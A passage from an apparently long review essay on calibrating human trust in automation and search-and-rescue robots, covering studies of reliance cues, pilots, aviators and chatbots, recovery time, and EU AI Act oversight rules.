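Okamura and Yamada's rule looks only at recent choices. It doesn't consider which tasks the person has seen the machine fail at, or whether a cue would change anything. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, use a neural network to predict the chance that a person will leave the next task to the machine, once with a cue and once without. They then compare both predictions with the machine's chance of success:

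benefit of the cue = |reliance without it − success| − |reliance with it − success|

The software gives the cue if the benefit, meaning the reduction in the gap between predicted reliance and the machine's chance of success, is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the machine has a 0.90 chance of success, and the network predicts reliance of 0.55 without a cue and 0.85 with one. The cue would shrink the gap from 0.35 to 0.05, a benefit of 0.30, so it is probably worth giving. If predicted reliance without a cue were 0.88, the cue would make the gap slightly larger, and the software would omit it.

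The test used 60 pictures of distorted letters and digits, which people could read themselves or leave to an AI. The AI had learned only two of the four styles of picture and was right half of the time overall. The cue showed the AI's confidence. The network, trained on the choices of 151 people, predicted with about 82% accuracy whether a person would use the AI. Another 52 people did the task with selective cues.

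When the software omitted cues at random, people's decisions about when to use the AI got worse as the number of cues fell. When it gave cues selectively, their decisions stayed about as good with fewer cues. The results for random omission came from the earlier group that had trained the network, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two conditions.

The method needs records from many people who have used the same machine, which a new robot won't have. It also has the same mistaken target as Du and colleagues' benchmark, which is that people should rely on a robot as often as it is likely to succeed. An operator whose robot has a 60% chance of success should rely on it every time if they would succeed 40% of the time by hand, and never if they would succeed 80% of the time.

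### A fighter cockpit and a chatbot

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to correct in real time how pilots divided their attention. Participants did combat-related tasks in a cockpit during live aerial manoeuvres, while autonomous software appeared to fly the aircraft. The researchers measured gaze and head position, and compared flights with and without the system. With the system, task performance and trust rose and mental workload fell.

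The performance and workload results are encouraging, but the rise in trust was an improvement only if pilots had trusted the software too little before. Smith and Schnell aimed to calibrate attention, which is easier to observe than trust and arguably matters more when somebody has to notice a failure.

Ding and colleagues tried to directly correct people's trust in their chatbot, CRiDiT. A standing warning to verify the output carefully had little effect. When it appeared alone during overtrust, the software's estimate of the person's trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Estimated trust also didn't change after 16 of the 25 times the researchers secretly made the chatbot worse.

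Explanations that added context raised estimated trust on 7 of 10 steps, which is unhelpful if somebody already overtrusts the system. They narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness on only one of four overtrust steps. Corrections to the chatbot's answers narrowed it on all six, but by raising the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness while the person's trust stayed about the same. Improving the system can be the best solution, but it isn't possible for a gripper that is already under the rubble.

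The software was also wrong about when to intervene. It started from a general benchmark that put the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, while people's initial trust averaged 0.66. It therefore classified all 15 sessions as starting in undertrust, for which the standard message was that people could rely on the system. At the chosen thresholds, it would have intervened on 103 of the 144 steps. A hidden researcher chose the corrections and explanations and when to give them, so these results can't establish what caused the changes. They do show that a calibration system can push people in the wrong direction if its starting estimate is poor.

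### One figure or one for each part?

No study seems to have directly tested whether a robot should show one figure for the whole machine or one for each part, but a single figure wouldn't show which part had become less reliable. The original search robot completes about 61% of its missions. That figure drops to 43% if the gripper's reliability falls from 0.70 to 0.50, or if sensing falls from 0.98 to 0.70. The operator needs to know which has happened, because they should take over the lifting if the gripper is at fault but recheck apparently empty spots if the sensors are.

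Separate figures would solve that problem but wouldn't show the operator how likely the mission is to succeed, because many people average probabilities that they should multiply. A reasonable design would calculate and show the mission's chance of success while the operator decides whether to send the robot in, then show separate figures once it is inside.

The nearest evidence comes from studies that Du and colleagues summarise. In Walliser, de Visser and Shaw's experiment with four drones, people who knew how often the drones correctly identified targets used a better strategy and performed better. In Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson's 2011 study of a single friend-or-foe aid, people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the reliability information than when it showed that information separately. The gripper's reliability figure might therefore belong next to the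 gripper's camera picture rather than in a table with five others.

Every extra figure also takes attention. If a glance takes two seconds, reading six figures once a minute would use a fifth of the operator's time. Cues meant to appear only when needed would take less attention, but mistaken cues accumulate across parts. If each of six parts triggers an unnecessary cue in 5% of minutes, the operator will get about 18 unnecessary cues an hour. False alarms from one gauge made people less willing to act on alarms from others, so mistaken cues about the gripper could also weaken the response to a justified cue about the sensor.

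Okamura and Yamada's rule would not work for every part. It detects overtrust only if the operator could do the task better by hand. Nobody can see heat through rubble, so H is close to zero for the thermal sensor, and the rule would never detect overtrust however badly the sensor performed. Localisation runs all the time, so the operator does not regularly choose between automatic and manual control, and the rule would have no such choices from which to infer trust. For both parts, the software would have to estimate whether the operator is checking enough, for example from gaze.

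The confidence estimates could also fail at the same time as the components they describe. If smoke makes a warm pipe look like a person, software that calculates its confidence from the same image may report 95%. A second sensor affected by the same smoke could agree, and the operator would see two high figures that are wrong for the same reason. Each estimate is in effect another component whose reliability the operator has to learn, often without feedback. Somebody would have to dig at dozens of spots that the sensor calls empty with 90% confidence to find out whether nine in ten of them are empty.

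## Does better calibrated trust make a system safer?

People who design confidence displays and warnings usually expect that if operators' trust matches what a machine can do, operators will rely on it when they should, and fewer missions will go wrong as a result. Several researchers have proposed this as a hypothesis, according to *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025).

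Calibration can be weakly correlated with mission success even when both correlations linking them are fairly strong. Suppose calibration has a correlation of 0.5 with appropriate reliance, and appropriate reliance has a correlation of 0.5 with mission success. If calibration affects success only through reliance, its correlation with success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it explains about 6% of the variance in success.

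### From trust to reliance

Ranes and colleagues tested the first link at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, completed four five-minute trials of a flight-related simulation. They did four tasks at once, each with its own automation, which they could switch on at any time or by accepting a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. At the start, the aviators rated their general tendency to trust technology, and after each trial they filled in the Trust in Automation Scale.

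Neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted prompts. The type of job did predict whether they switched it on unprompted:

| Job | Trials in which aviators switched it on unprompted |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 |

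Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they were busier. The automation's reliability had no detectable effect on how much they used it.

This result is weaker evidence against the first link than it seems. The aviators gave one trust score per trial for four separate aids, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether they used the aids they trusted most. The sample was also small. With 17 people and one trust score each, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation were about 0.63 or higher, though the four scores per person on the second questionnaire help somewhat.

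Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators considered both 70% and 90% good enough. If the automation did better than a person doing four jobs at once, using it equally at both levels was sensible, and a more accurate opinion of it wouldn't have changed anything. Aviators scored about one point higher for each extra 10% of the time they used it, although they didn't find the work any easier. But they chose how much to use it, so the automation may not explain the whole difference in scores.

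People's behaviour doesn't always match their attitudes in other settings either. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review cases where people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk is high. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

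In Lee's simulated plant, however, trust and self-confidence helped explain when people used the automatic controllers. So trust probably influences reliance somewhat, but an overloaded operator may have stronger reasons than trust to hand over a job.

### From calibration to performance

*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) found little association between how well people's trust was calibrated and how well they performed an automation-aided task or detected the aid's failures.

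A simple model shows why the association could be weak even if people choose sensibly. Suppose an aid is 90% reliable, and an operator who correctly expects to succeed 75% of the time by hand uses whichever option they think is better:

| Operator's estimate of the aid | Calibration gap | Choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.10 | Aid | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0 | Aid | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | Aid | 0.90 |
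| 0.70 | −0.20 | By hand | 0.75 |

The first three operators do equally well, although two of them are wrong about the aid. Misjudging the aid lowers performance only if it changes whether the operator relies on it. When the aid is much better than the operator, only a large error changes that choice. When the two are nearly equal, a small error is enough, but the wrong choice then has little effect on performance.

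An operator can correctly estimate how reliable a system is overall without knowing when it has failed. To find the scan that missed a survivor, the operator needs information specific to that scan, such as a warm patch in the camera image.

In some tasks, overtrust would even produce the best score. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which people compared faces with the help of a 95% accurate algorithm. People who trusted the algorithm more, relative to their confidence in themselves, improved more with its help (a correlation of 0.32). But both those who trusted it and those who didn't still scored below 95% on average, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Someone who thought the algorithm was infallible and accepted every answer would have scored about 95%, but they would do badly if the algorithm got worse, since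 they would have no reason to start checking.

The icing experiment with instructor pilots is more encouraging, since a live confidence display reduced stalls. But it is weaker evidence about trust, because a pilot can use a low confidence reading to reject one piece of advice without changing their opinion of the aid.

### Is calibration the right aim?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers now apply trust calibration to problems it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is, correctly, the shorter one. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

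The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurement, but "which path is shorter?" was the wrong question, and waiting or turning back might have been better. Benk and Sokol call a decision "small-world" if people can list the possible situations and consequences, and can at least in principle learn the probabilities. In a "large-world" decision, some of these are unknowable, and people may not have settled what they want. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the machine's answer with, and large-world decisions often don't have one. The AI may also change the user's goals, which changes the standard for judging it.

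They therefore want AI tools to help people work out what the decision is and how to make it, as well as recommend an option. Trusting a recommendation is then a form of delegating, which is one strategy among others, such as following a rule or proceeding in small steps.

For a rescue team, whether the gripper will hold a block is close to a small-world question, but whether to search the east wing now or wait for engineers to prop up the ceiling is much less so. A robot could answer every question accurately and the team could still send it to the wrong place.

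A better mathematical definition of appropriate reliance may not be enough. Benk and Sokol object that a 2024 framework, which defines it using statistical decision theory, assumes known payoffs and a settled decision problem. They also concede that their own alternative is hard to evaluate, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision successful, however sound the reasoning behind it.

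They show that calibration isn't enough for good decisions, but not that it does harm, and they say that trust still matters. Large decisions also depend on small ones. A commander deciding about the east wing still needs to know whether the robot's map is accurate, which engineers can test.

### Learning by working together

Johnson and Bradshaw argue that designers should plan how people and machines depend on each other. If an operator can see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it, they can continually test how far to trust it as they work together. Hoffman and colleagues also view trusting as continual exploration, so operators never finish calibrating their trust.

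This describes a long mission more realistically than a single trust score does. Calibration is still necessary, because an operator who explores a robot's abilities has to end up with roughly correct expectations. Exploration is also limited, because operators shouldn't test whether the gripper can hold a slab by lifting one above a survivor, and they are unlikely to encounter a failure that happens once in 10,000 missions.

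Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, tested part of Johnson and Bradshaw's case. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each did a simulated search and rescue with a software agent called RescueBot. The groups differed in how the person and RescueBot could remove obstacles and carry victims. RescueBot also gave advice before three bursts of rain. It was right the first time, wrong the second and right the third. After each burst, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and rated their trust from 1 to 5:

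| Group | First rating | Second rating | Third rating | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each had separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Could act jointly to save time | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Had to act jointly | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

The last column compares trust with the share of advice that had been correct so far, which was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint action made calibration more accurate, though they didn't test whether the correlations differed.

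A correlation measures whether trust rises and falls with accuracy, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. The standard is also odd, because one correct piece of advice hardly shows that RescueBot is 100% reliable. Somebody who initially considers every level of reliability equally likely should put the chance of good advice at 67% after the first burst and 50% after the second, a drop of 17 points. If we rescale the ratings to 0–100, trust dropped by 14 to 17 points in the groups without joint action and by about 27 or 28 in the groups with it. Compared with the expected 17-point drop, the people who worked jointly overreacted. The rescaling is arbitrary, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but a larger reaction to an error isn't necessarily more accurate.

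Joint action had no detectable effect on how often participants followed good advice and rejected bad advice, or on how often the rain injured them. Participants could not know in advance that the second warning would be wrong, and each decided only three times whether to follow advice, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest benefit.

### When the robot changes

Many new robots use a learned policy, software that has learned from data how to choose the robot's actions. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that such a robot may improve while the user still pictures it as it was during training, or its hardware may wear out while the user's confidence grows because nothing has gone wrong. They think the second case matters most, and single-session studies can't detect it.

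An update can also improve a robot on average and make it more dangerous. Suppose an update changes the gripper's reliability like this (the figures are invented):

| Blocks | Share of all blocks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Wet | 5% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The manufacturer could truthfully call the update an improvement. But an operator who expected 0.95 for every block was nearly right before the update, and afterwards slightly undertrusts the gripper on dry blocks and overtrusts it by 0.55 on wet ones. A new environment can cause similar miscalibration without an update, for example when a robot that has worked only in dry buildings enters a flooded one.

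Frequent updates also give operators little time to learn how reliable each version is. With three missions a week and an update every month, an operator sees about 13 missions with each version. If all 13 succeed, the operator can rule out only failure rates above about 21%, with 95% confidence. Earlier missions still count as evidence if the update did not change the relevant software. Operators therefore need to know which components changed and what those components feed into, because a new camera program can change the planner's routes even if the planner itself is the same.

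Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", in which new users experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. The same reasoning supports repeating the sessions briefly after any update that changes what the robot can do. They also recommend comparing users' estimates with measured performance over repeated sessions, and reporting overestimates and underestimates separately.

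### Calibrated trust with no time to act

Suppose the gripper holds 99% of slabs and the operator's estimate is exactly 0.99, so the calibration gap is zero. The robot lifts a slab one metre above a trapped survivor, and the gripper slips. The slab takes about 0.45 seconds to fall, so an operator who needs a full second to notice and react will be too late to help. In 10,000 such lifts, about 100 slabs will fall on a survivor.

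An operator who believed the gripper never slipped would have the same 100 accidents if they made the same lifts, because the calibrated operator knows that about one lift in 100 will fail, but not which one.

Let R be the gripper's reliability and C the chance that somebody or something prevents harm after a slip. The chance of an accident on each lift is

(1 − R) × (1 − C)

Trust can affect C by changing how closely the operator watches, but only if there is time to act. Here are some invented figures for accidents in 10,000 lifts with the same 99% reliable gripper:

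| Time between failure and harm | Operator watches closely | Operator rarely looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| 5 seconds | 20 | 80 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 10 |

Better calibrated trust could prevent the most accidents in the second row, where attention makes a large difference. In the first row, the designer has to prevent them instead. A mechanical catch that stops nine falling slabs in ten would reduce the accidents from 100 to 10, without changing the gripper's reliability or the operator's opinion of it. The F-16's ground-collision system likewise doesn't depend on the pilot reacting in time.

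Calibration still helps in the first row, but before the lift, when the operator is deciding whether to use the machine. An operator who knows that one lift in 100 will fail beyond recovery can brace the slab first, move the survivor or refuse the lift. Recovery limits the harm after the machine has failed.

Pagliarani and colleagues measure the two separately. For perceived capability, they compare users' estimates with test results. For recovery, they measure how long the robot takes to return to a safe state, how far it exceeds its safety limits on the way and how often it doesn't recover at all. One of their safety measures is

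margin = 1 − contact force / maximum allowed force

If the limit is 100 newtons, a push of 120 newtons gives a margin of −0.2, even if the person expected exactly that force. Resilience has also become a more prominent aim in research on trust. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), a later review co-written by one of the two researchers who wrote the standard definition of trust, concerns design for "responsivity and resilience".

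### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes certain safety components. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the output, and to intervene or stop the system in a safe state.

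The article therefore covers both calibration and recovery. It requires only awareness of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a standing warning, but such a warning had little effect on people's trust in the CRiDiT chatbot. The requirement for a safe stop could do more to make a robot safer, if the operator has time to use it.

As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The 2028 date applies to AI that the Act covers as part of a robot. The amending law also changes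 the EU's regulations on machinery and civil aviation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so manufacturers of robots and aircraft will have to check those rules too.
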